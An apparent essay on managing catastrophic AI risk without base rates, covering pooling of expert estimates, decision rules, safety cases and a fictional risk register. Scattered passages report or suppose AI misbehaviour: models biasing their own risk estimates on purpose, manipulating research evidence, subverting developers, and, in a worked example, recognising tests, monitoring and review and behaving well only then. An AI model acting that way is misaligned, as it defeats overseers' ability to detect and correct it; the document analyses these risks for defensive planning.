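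Another problem is that the steps depend on each other. Suppose one of the ten yearly attempts comes from a skilled group that gets past the safeguards half the time, then succeeds half the time, and causes a billion dollars of damage in one success out of ten. The other nine come from amateurs who sometimes get past the safeguards but never achieve anything. Averaged over all ten attempts, the three probabilities can still be 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. But the skilled group alone creates a yearly risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, fifty times the original estimate. The analysts used the average attacker at every step, but attackers who pass the first step are unusually good at the next ones.

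Errors in the estimates can also be linked. An analyst who underestimates the AI will probably do so at every step. If the three errors in the Monte Carlo example always moved together, the average risk would be more than 0.003, over three times the tolerance. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Modelling every link is hard because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. SaferAI reduces the problem by asking for each step's probability assuming the previous step succeeded. It also takes all the numbers in each simulation run from a single expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together.

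More detail doesn't necessarily help. The workshop's participants warned that a complicated model with poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. For example, SaferAI's results appendix gives the lower end of its ransomware estimate to a hundredth of a cent, as $8,803,585.3608, even though the upper end is 200 times higher. Britain's National Risk Register avoids this false precision by placing each threat in a broad band of likelihood. The invented developer could do the same, reporting a best guess between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and stating that the true figure could be in the next band up.

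In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh identifies six measurement problems in developers' safety frameworks and asks for measures that are both reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to. SaferAI's simulated experts disagree with each other less than the human ones do, so their estimates seem more reliable, but they may not be valid because five versions of the same language model may share the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI to estimate the risks of AI, and they worry that more capable models might bias their answers on purpose.

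### Why publish uncertain numbers?

Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let critics find the exact point of disagreement. If one expert thinks that 10 gangs will use AI to attack small companies and another thinks 60, they can debate the number of gangs. If both had written "high risk", they might never have noticed that they disagreed. The methodology paper adds that a forecast of a "significant" increase in damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase will look wrong if losses stay flat.

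This works well for ransomware, where losses appear every year, but much less well for a billion-dollar attack, because years without one provide little evidence about whether a forecast of 1 in 2,000 is right. Jackson and colleagues found no solution to this problem, but they suggest checking parts of a model separately and testing whether its conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. Within weeks, the invented developer could check its estimate that one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards. It has no comparable way to check its estimate that one success in a hundred costs a billion dollars.

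SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage, but thinks they can help to set priorities. Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of total risk. In the four-step model, halving any one of the probabilities halves the risk, whatever the other numbers are. But the comparisons still depend on including the right paths to harm. Once the invented developer includes theft of its model, halving the failure rate of its filters cuts the total risk by only a quarter, because a stolen model has no filters. Helping likely targets defend themselves, so that half as many attacks succeed, would still halve the total.

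## How can a developer decide when the estimates disagree?

The invented developer has a more capable model ready, and it asks three experts for the yearly chance that criminals misuse it for a billion-dollar cyberattack. They answer 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.02 (these figures are also fictional). The median is 0.0005, half the tolerance of 0.001. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is about 0.0008, also within the tolerance. The arithmetic mean is about 0.007, seven times the tolerance. If nobody has written down which average to use, whoever fills in the spreadsheet can determine whether the model launches by choosing one.

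### Three experts, three averages

If exactly one expert is right and the board has no idea which, the arithmetic mean is the probability of an attack. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are estimating the same quantity and are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. The median protects the company against one careless or dishonest answer.

The averages differ most in how much influence they give the highest estimate. With the two lower answers held fixed, the arithmetic mean exceeds the tolerance once the third expert's answer is above about 0.0025. The geometric mean exceeds it only if that answer is above 0.04. The median never does, even if the third expert is certain that an attack will happen. Low answers affect the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, so a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero but hardly changes the arithmetic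 mean.

For catastrophes, the arithmetic mean is probably the better default, because expected damage is proportional to the probability, not to its logarithm. But it lets one alarmist block a launch. This panel would need 36 more experts, all answering 0.0005, to bring its arithmetic mean under the tolerance.

The developer should choose the rule for pooling estimates, the panel and the experts' weights before anyone sees an estimate. Otherwise, managers and staff who disagree about whether to launch can each accurately cite the summary that supports their view, such as the median or the mean. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance beforehand because a company could otherwise adjust it to fit the result, and the same reason applies to the pooling rule.

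Before averaging the estimates, though, the board should find out why the experts disagree. Suppose the middle expert accepts the developer's four-step risk model, in which one serious attempt in ten gets past the safeguards. The optimist thinks only one in a hundred does, which gives an estimate of 0.00005. The pessimist thinks one attempt a year comes from a skilled group like the one described earlier, but gives it a 40% chance of success once past the safeguards, which gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The three disagree mostly about who the attackers are and how well the safeguards hold up against them, and the developer can investigate both.

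### Five decision rules, one launch

Suppose the developer has three options for the coming year. Launching to everyone would bring $60 million in benefits. Restricting the model to vetted customers would bring $20 million and cut the risk by 90%. Waiting would bring no benefits and, for now, cost nothing. A successful attack would cause $5 billion in damage on average, since $1 billion is only the minimum. The table shows each option's benefits minus its expected damage, in millions of dollars.

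| If this estimate is right (fictional) | Launch to everyone | Vetted customers only | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 59.8 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 57.5 | 19.8 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −40.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 25.8 | 16.6 | 0 |

**Expected loss.** A board that minimises expected loss, net of benefits, would launch to everyone, even though the average risk is seven times its tolerance. The two rules conflict because a tolerance caps the risk regardless of how much money the launch would make. The board would switch to the vetted release if the average attack cost $10 billion instead of $5 billion, because the full launch would then lose $8.5 million on average. The calculation also subtracts other people's losses from the company's gains as if the same people received both.

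The board could set **a limit on an upper percentile**, such as requiring 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001. If each expert gets equal weight, a third of the weight goes to 0.02, so the full launch fails. The vetted release also fails, because its risk would be 0.002 if the pessimist is right. The developer's earlier Monte Carlo result would have failed too, because its 95th percentile was about 0.0034. This rule accounts for uncertainty, but it rewards false confidence, because an analyst can meet the limit by narrowing the ranges without making anything safer. It also ignores how high the risk is beyond the chosen percentile.

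Under **minimax regret**, the developer picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much less it yields than the best option would have, given what turns out to be true. The largest regret from launching to everyone is $50 million, if the pessimist is right. The largest regret is about $40 million for the vetted release and about $60 million for waiting, both if the optimist is right, so the board would choose the vetted release. The rule's main attraction is that the board doesn't need to decide how likely each expert is to be right.

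The standard objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for $85 million in benefits and five times the risk. This option's maximum regret is $425 million, which occurs if the pessimist is right. But it raises the best possible outcome under the optimist's estimate, so the maximum regret of the vetted release rises to about $64 million. The full launch's maximum regret stays at $50 million, which is now the lowest. A manager could therefore get the full launch approved by adding a reckless alternative to the list of options.

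Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed **robust decision making** for problems where people can't agree on probabilities, and water agencies have used it to plan for an uncertain climate. Analysts run a plan through a model under many combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which the plan fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

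The developer can apply a small version of this method to the four-step model. Each of the model's three probabilities can be a third of the best guess, equal to it, or three times it, which makes 27 combinations. The full launch exceeds the tolerance in 10 of them, including 6 in which the safeguards fail 30% of the time. If the developer made its safeguards fail a third as often, 4 combinations would still exceed the tolerance. Only 1 would if the developer released the model only to vetted customers. That 1 in 27 isn't a probability, because nobody has claimed that the combinations are equally likely. The combinations also leave out the pessimist's skilled group. Once the analysts add it, the vetted release exceeds the tolerance unless the vetting keeps that group out, so the developer learns what the vetting has to achieve. The method is good for improving plans, but the developer still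 needs a tolerance to define what counts as failure.

The best-known version of the **precautionary principle** is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations summit on the environment. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't settle whether to launch. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its promoters prove it safe, which would rule out both kinds of release.

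The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every option, because waiting has risks too. A board told to avoid any unproven risk of catastrophe could neither launch a new model nor wait. Suppose billion-dollar cyberattacks from all causes happen once every five years, and the model would help defenders prevent 2% of them. Waiting a year would then mean 0.004 more expected attacks. That is eight times the middle expert's estimate of the misuse risk, but a fifth of the pessimist's.

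The philosopher Stephen Gardiner makes the precautionary principle usable by limiting when it applies. He argues that choosing the option with the best worst case is reasonable when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face disaster under the other options. An engineered pandemic fits these conditions better than a billion-dollar cyberattack, which would be terrible but which a large economy would survive. However, a company usually won't meet the second condition, because it will care a lot about the gains it gives up.

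### Ways to rely less on the probability

Engineers build lift cables to hold several times the load they expect. A developer could similarly require the pooled estimate to be no more than a tenth of the tolerance, or treat a model as dangerous some way before it reaches a capability threshold. The size of the margin is hard to choose. Even a factor of ten may be too small, because the pessimist's estimate is 40 times the middle one. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in 2024 the company dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing method, because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That reason is fair, but it supports a bigger margin at least as well as an unspecified one.

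If-then commitments replace the probability with a level of ability and a safeguard that the developer must have before its model passes that level. The shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 have this form. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he didn't specify the initial limit or when it might take effect. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could also move as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Some flexibility is unavoidable, but a commitment with neither number filled in doesn't yet bind anyone. The invented developer could fill them in by committing that, if the model scores above 60%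 on its hacking test, it won't release the model generally until hired experts fail to get past the safeguards in 95 of 100 attempts. All three experts could accept that rule while disagreeing about the risk.

Staged release limits the damage while the disagreement lasts. OpenAI moves models from sandboxed research to use by its own staff and then to the public, and relies on different protections along the way. In training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, OpenAI leans on containment and monitoring and now thinks that frontier training should have no live internet access. A company can also withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but it can't recall weights it has published. (Nor can it recall whatever a criminal has already learned from the model.)

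Staged release yields less evidence than people tend to hope. If the vetted release attracts an average of one serious attempt a year instead of the usual ten, a three-month stage has a 78% chance of passing without any. The developer would then have no new information about the people it is worried about.

The developer could instead pay for a test that might change the decision. Suppose it hires a highly skilled team to attack the safeguards 20 times. Beforehand, the pessimist predicts that half the attacks will succeed, the middle expert predicts one in ten, and the optimist predicts one in a hundred. The developer then reweights the experts by how probable the actual result was under each prediction. After 1 success in 20, the pessimist has almost no weight left and the arithmetic mean falls to 0.0003. After 10 successes, it rises to 0.02. Five successes would leave it at about 0.007,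 where it started, so the test could be a waste of money.

If the red-team test always revealed which expert was right, the board would launch to everyone in two cases and choose the vetted release in the third. The average payoff would rise from $25.8 million to $42.4 million, so even a perfect test is worth at most about $17 million, and that limit covers both the test and any delay. A study that refined the estimate of the average ransom payment would be worth nothing here, because no result would change the board's choice. If the hired red team is less capable than the criminals the pessimist has in mind, however, its failure would wrongly discredit the pessimist.

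OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A company can accept this precaution because a pause of a few hours causes little disruption and is reversible.

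### Safety cases

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model is acceptably safe to release to the public", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one can be supported by evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The last is meant for much more powerful systems, and the developer must still show that the advisers are credible.

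The invented developer's safety case might claim that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 because skilled attackers rarely get past the safeguards, thieves can't steal the weights, and staff would cut off an attacker before the damage reached $1 billion. The pessimist disputes the first of these reasons. Averaging the estimates reduces that objection to one of three numbers, and taking the median removes its effect on the result. The main advantage of a safety case over pooling, and a large one, is that the developer has to answer the objection with test results or a better safeguard.

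Safety cases fail when the people writing them set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the case as paperwork. A safety case can also leave out a path to disaster, or go out of date when somebody finds a new security flaw. Anthropic's policy describes another problem, which aircraft don't have. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may have manipulated the evidence.

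Researchers also disagree about what a proper safety case looks like. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see significant limitations in the versions from AI alignment research, compared with practice in industries that have long used safety cases.

Anthropic moved toward this approach in the third version of its policy. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each level of capability. The company found such lists too rigid for future models, so the policy now describes the "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make. For a model that could help people with basic technical training produce known biological or chemical weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the model or steal it. For a model that could automate AI research,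 the argument has to cover threats from the developer's own chief executive and from attackers backed by the most capable states.

These are among the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. It promises to delay development in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, and the other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably capable models can make strong arguments, in which case it will match their overall level of protection before continuing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A company that is unsure about its rivals, as companies usually are, therefore remains free to proceed.

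The standard itself is also vague. "Significantly more likely" could mean twice as likely or ten times as likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge which arguments are adequate. None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, and the policy uses "catastrophic" only for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The invented developer could therefore copy the policy word for word without having to make an argument about its billion-dollar attack.

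OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Moving the safety argument forward from release to training makes sense after a summer in which unreleased models attacked outsiders. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

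The most useful parts of the proposal deal with disagreement. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how they work. Someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

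Giving each reviewer a veto is itself a strict pooling rule. If the three experts held vetoes and applied the tolerance, the pessimist would stop the launch, just as if the board had used the highest estimate. But if each reviewer wrongly rejects a safe run 10% of the time, independently of the others, three reviewers would block 27% of safe runs and ten would block 65%. In practice, senior colleagues at one company share information and incentives, so they are more likely to make the same mistake, whether that is rejecting a safe run or approving an unsafe one.

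thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like more veto points, including the board and technical staff. He considers OpenAI's list far better than current practice, but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusts the habit of listing risks one by one. That worry is hard to answer. A developer can show that it has dealt with every item on a list, but not that the list is complete.

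OpenAI has since asked outsiders to test some specific claims. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the plan for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The plan includes testing whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Such narrow claims are easier to refute than "the model is safe", so they are better to build on.

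### What is left for the appetite statement

A developer that uses safety cases still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A numerical tolerance would give developers a figure to aim for when they write such a case. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to stay quantitative despite the uncertainty, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one.

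The other methods also require a choice about risk, but they express it in different terms. With a percentile limit, the board must decide how confident it wants to be; with staged release, how many people may use a model that the company doesn't yet understand; and with an if-then commitment, which test result is good enough. A company that adopts these methods and drops its appetite statement still makes all of these choices, but its board may not notice them.

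The invented developer would do better to keep its tolerance and add the missing rules. Its statement could read: "The arithmetic mean of our experts' estimates must not exceed 1 in 1,000 per year. If any single estimate exceeds 1 in 100, we will not proceed until we have tested the reason for it." The full launch fails both conditions. The vetted release passes, with a mean of about 0.0007 and a highest estimate of 0.002, so the developer can go ahead with it while the hired team attacks the safeguards. The 1 in 100 limit is a value judgement, no more scientific than the original 1 in 1,000, but the board would have set it before knowing which launch it would block.

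## What should a risk register for catastrophic AI risk contain?

The hypothetical developer's likelihoods come from a risk model, a few test results and a good deal of opinion. A reader who sees only "0.0005" in the risk register's likelihood column can't tell how much each contributed.

### The fields

Campos and colleagues suggest that each entry could name an owner, give the risk level, list the key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs), map the KRIs to the KCIs, and set out an action plan. They want developers to update the register continuously so that any employee can look up the current state of a risk.

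The executive who runs the product should probably own the risk of misuse of a public model. A safety researcher may understand the risk better but often can't switch off access to the model. The risk level has an inherent and a residual figure, and Campos and colleagues take both from the company's riskiest model. An average over all its models would fall whenever the company released a small, harmless one.

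The KRIs include the model's test scores, but Campos and colleagues also want developers to track signs from outside the model, such as criminals using language models more often, or new tools that make an existing model more capable. Either can raise the risk while the model stays the same. For each KRI level, the mapping states which KCI level the safeguards must reach and how much residual risk the developer expects. The action plan needs deadlines, resources and the names of the people responsible.

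Most of these fields would suit any large company. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) also has organisations document scenarios with a likelihood and an impact, but the impact is on the organisation's own assets. A billion-dollar attack through misuse of a model would mostly damage other people's assets, so a developer that borrows an ordinary template has to change what the severity column measures.

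A risk without a base rate needs four more fields: the source of each estimate, its range, the assumptions it rests on, and the evidence that would change it. Without a source, an estimate based on 100 tests looks the same as an analyst's guess. A range discourages the board from treating a figure like 0.0005 as a measurement. The assumptions give a reviewer something specific to check, and one may prove false long before a catastrophe happens. The evidence field is probably the most useful, because a risk owner who has written down what would change her mind will find it harder to dismiss that evidence later. If she can't think of any such evidence, the board should doubt whether the estimate means much.

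### One entry in full

The entry below covers misuse of the model the invented developer currently offers. It uses the four-step risk model, in which criminals make ten serious attempts a year. Without safeguards, all ten would go ahead, so the inherent risk is 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year. The safeguards fail one time in ten, which reduces the risk to 0.0005 a year.

| Field | Entry (all details fictional) |
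|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals misuse the model through the company's own service for a cyberattack costing $1 billion or more |
| Owner | Head of product, who may suspend access without anyone's approval |
| Tolerance | 0.001 a year, covering every route by which misuse of the model leads to such an attack |
| Inherent risk | 0.005 a year (90% range: 0.001 to 0.024) |
| Residual risk | 0.0005 a year (90% range: 0.00007 to 0.0034; average: 0.00098) |
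| KRIs | Score on the hacking test: 60%. Serious misuse attempts: 10 a year |
| KCI | Share of hired attackers' attempts that get past the safeguards: estimated at 10%, not yet tested |
| Mapping | At a score of 60%, safeguards must stop 80% of attacks; at 75%, 90%; at 90%, 98%. Each pair gives a residual risk of 0.001. Above 90%, no release |
| Sources | Attempts: company logs and police reports. Safeguard failures: analysts' judgement. Success of attacks: records of past break-ins. Size of damage: extrapolation from smaller losses |
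| Assumptions | Attackers who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than the rest. Targets' defences don't get worse |
| Evidence that would change the estimate | Hired attackers succeed in 6 of 20 attempts (risk rises to about 0.0012). Logs show a group that often gets past the safeguards. Any AI-assisted attack costs over $100 million |
| Action plan | Head of security: 100 attempts by hired attackers by 31 March, budget $400,000. Risk team: two insurers' estimates of the chance of a $1 billion loss by 30 June |
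| Stopping condition | Suspend general access if hired attackers succeed in more than 12 of 100 attempts. Hold back any model that scores above 60% until they fail in at least 95 of 100, or 98 if it scores above 75% |

The mapping would let the current model's safeguards fail 20 times in 100, but the stopping condition allows only 12. The mapping multiplies best guesses, with no margin for error. If the developer instead uses the average risk, which accounts for errors in the other two probabilities, the residual risk reaches the tolerance when the safeguards fail about 13% of the time.

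A limit of 12 will sometimes give the wrong result. The developer will wrongly suspend access in about one test out of five if the safeguards fail 10% of the time, and wrongly pass them in about one test out of 40 if they fail 20% of the time. That is a reasonable balance when the risk is a catastrophe.

None of the indicators measures the 1 in 100 chance that a successful attack costs $1 billion, and the insurers can offer little more than a second opinion on that estimate.

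### Why a coloured grid misranks catastrophes

Many companies summarize their risks in a risk matrix. They score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and color the result green, yellow or red. Suppose the invented developer scores an annual likelihood below 1% as 1, from 1% to 5% as 2, and above 50% as 5. It scores a severity of $1 million to $10 million as 3, and above $100 million as 5.

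| Risk (fictional) | Yearly chance | Damage | Grid score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 60% | $2 million | 5 × 3 = 15 | $1.2 million |
| Billion-dollar attack, best guess | 0.05% | $5 billion on average | 1 × 5 = 5 | $2.5 million |
| Billion-dollar attack, pessimist's estimate | 2% | $5 billion on average | 2 × 5 = 10 | $100 million |

On the best guess, the attack has twice the expected loss of the outage but a third of its score. On the pessimist's estimate, the attack's expected loss is more than 80 times the outage's, but it still ranks lower. The top severity band has no ceiling, so a $5 billion attack scores the same as a $101 million one. The fortyfold rise in probability between the two estimates only moves the likelihood score from 1 to 2, which doubles the overall score.

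The risk analyst Tony Cox found that grids of probability against impact can rank risks worse than chance would. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that discusses his proof, explains that this happens when probability falls as impact rises. Many registers fit this pattern because they list frequent mild events alongside rare severe ones.

In a simplified example, a grid has two bands on each axis, split at 0.5, with severity measured as a share of the worst possible loss. Every risk on the list has a probability and severity that add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both axes, so it is green. A risk with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is high on one axis, so it is yellow. But the expected loss is 0.14 for the green risk and only 0.035 for the yellow one. The grid ranks every green-yellow pair on this list incorrectly, while tossing a coin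 would get half of them right. This happens because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are close together.

The developer's grid underrated the severe risk and this one overrates it, so moving every catastrophe up a colour wouldn't solve the problem. The colours can also be inconsistent. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers in a review of risk matrices coloured them illogically, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

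A developer can still use a grid to give its board a quick overview. It should base decisions on the probabilities and severities themselves, starting by comparing each residual risk with its tolerance.

### How Britain scores events with little history

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It describes each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The government then estimates how likely that scenario is over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, which can change faster.

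Officials use data, models and expert analysis to assess accidents and natural hazards. For an attack, they consider whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether those people are capable of it, and how vulnerable the targets are. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, explains that officials combine these three judgements into one percentage, but it gives no formula. The invented developer's risk model similarly estimates how many criminals try, how many get past the safeguards and how many attacks succeed. It multiplies these estimates, which is easier for an outsider to check than the officials' method.

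The British method also rates confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that could change the result. On the charts in the 2023 edition, lines extending from each dot show the uncertainty. The likelihood scale is logarithmic, with each band covering probabilities about five times higher than the one below. This suits rare events better than the invented developer's grid, but the lowest band still covers everything under 0.2%. The developer's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 per year is almost exactly 0.2% over two years. The British scale could therefore show a breach, but not whether the developer was just inside its tolerance or a hundred times below it.

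The register gives a likelihood even for "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The government puts it at 5% to 25% over five years, or roughly 1% to 6% a year. This estimate has some basis because other pandemics have happened. An AI developer could also look for a broader class of events that has a history, such as cyberattacks by criminals with new tools, but it would have to defend the comparison.

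Risks with even less evidence may never get a score. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an undated internal guide to an earlier edition of the assessment. In general, a risk needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, or credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. Officials placed risks that fell short "under review", and one possible reason was that there wasn't enough evidence to assess them. An AI developer shouldn't copy that rule, because its worst risks may be the ones with the least evidence. It should list them with a very wide range and plan the research that would narrow it. (The guide also converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low. Such slips are easy to make with small probabilities, so a register should write them in one consistent form.)

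Planning for one scenario can also leave a country unprepared for a different version of the same danger. Until 2023, the published register's pandemic scenario was an illness like influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The UK's *National Risk Register* (2025) says the government has begun using multiple, varied scenarios.

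The invented developer in particular should not leave highly unlikely extremes out of its register. If 1% of billion-dollar attacks cost $100 billion each, they alone would account for $1 billion of the $5 billion average. Larger attacks need stricter limits, so the register should have separate entries for those limits, for example at $10 billion and $100 billion.

### Adding up the entries

The developer's entry for misuse is at half the tolerance, and theft of the model, which needs its own entry, takes up the other half. Somebody has to add the two entries together, because each owner can accurately report a risk at half the tolerance when the company has no tolerance left.

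The total risk grows as entries are added, just as it does when ten developers each use up the same tolerance. If a register contains ten independent catastrophic risks, each with a probability of 0.001 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year (1 − 0.999¹⁰) and 9.5% over ten years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A board could approve all ten entries separately without noticing how much risk it had accepted in total. To keep the total at 0.001 a year, it could allow each entry only about 0.0001 on average.

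The risks are unlikely to be independent. The internal guide that the Covid-19 inquiry published distinguishes two kinds of connection. "Linked" risks share a cause, or one causes the other. "Compound" risks have separate causes, but one makes the other much worse, as when a cyberattack takes hospitals offline during an epidemic. Officials recorded both kinds but scored only single events.

Theft of the model's weights is a shared cause, because one theft makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud all more likely. Shared causes don't always raise the chance that something goes wrong. If the ten risks could only happen together, the yearly chance of any catastrophe would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but all ten would happen at once. A board that assumes the risks are independent can therefore overestimate the chance of a catastrophe and underestimate its severity.

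A shared cause is more dangerous when it defeats several safeguards against the same risk. As a fictional example, suppose a developer relies on three checks to catch a model that would sabotage its work: tests before release, automated monitoring and staff review. If each check misses such a model one time in ten, and the misses are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model can recognise all three checks and behaves well during them, the chance that it gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. A risk owner who multiplied the three failure rates would record a probability about fifty times too low.

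The developer should therefore give each shared cause, such as theft or deception, its own entry that lists the other entries it would make worse. When the developer simulates its total risk, it should first draw whether the weights have been stolen and, if they have, use the higher probabilities for the entries that theft would make worse.

Reading entries separately also leads to poor choices about what to fix. Safety measures are commonly ranked and then funded from the top until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems*, points out that this can miss the best overall set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose the invented developer can afford two projects, and the two ranked highest are filters that use the same detection software. If criminals learn to fool that software, both filters fail. One filter and a lower-ranked project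 to prevent theft could be the better purchase.

### How risks get onto the list

Campos and colleagues start with published catalogues of known risks, such as the AI Risk Repository. They think a developer should leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should document why.

Current frameworks are much narrower. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies they scored monitor only two to four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they left others out. Cohere does explain why it excludes the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously. It considers research on the likelihood of this risk too immature. Under Campos and colleagues' standard, however, immature research is a reason to keep a risk on the list.

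The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways that companies in this industry body, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, look for extreme risks. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might enable it, or start with what a model can do and ask how someone could misuse it. The Forum recommends combining both. It considers frontier frameworks especially valuable for risks where AI adds danger beyond existing tools and there is a credible path to severe, widespread harm that could be sudden or irreversible.

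Those tests are sensible for deciding which risks need the strictest controls, but too narrow for the whole register. The last test, for example, could exclude harm that builds up slowly. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta also include "measurable" among their criteria, and a strict reading of that word would exclude many risks with no base rate. A developer can keep a long register and reserve its most demanding safeguards for a short list within it.

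Catalogues contain only risks that somebody has already thought of. Open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without keeping to set categories, can find others. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents. Even if its developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. If testers discover this, the developer should revise its risk model. All twelve companies scored 10% or less both on committing to a process for finding new areas of risk and on using red-team results to update their risk models.

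Incident reports are another source of entries. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, an agent left instructions for later agents. A developer that read about this could add an entry for separate copies of a model cooperating over the open internet, even if its own tests had never shown such cooperation.

A developer can roughly estimate how many risks it has missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two red teams work separately. The first finds 12 serious problems and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

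The British government prepares for unlisted risks by planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. An AI developer could similarly practise cutting off all access to a model, tracing what it has done and warning likely victims, whatever the cause. It could also set aside part of its tolerance for risks missing from the register. If the invented developer set aside a fifth, or 0.0002, for unlisted routes to a billion-dollar attack, the risks from misuse and theft would together exceed the remaining 0.0008, and it would have to reduce one of them. A fifth is an arbitrary share, but a developer that sets aside nothing is assuming that its list is complete.

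### When the register becomes a filing exercise

BP had a risk register for the Macondo well, which blew out in 2010, so keeping one isn't enough. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative". They also note that managers have incentives to pass on good news, so senior leaders may hear only a small fraction of what they need to know. A risk owner whose bonus depends on a low residual risk has a reason to choose the lower of two plausible estimates.

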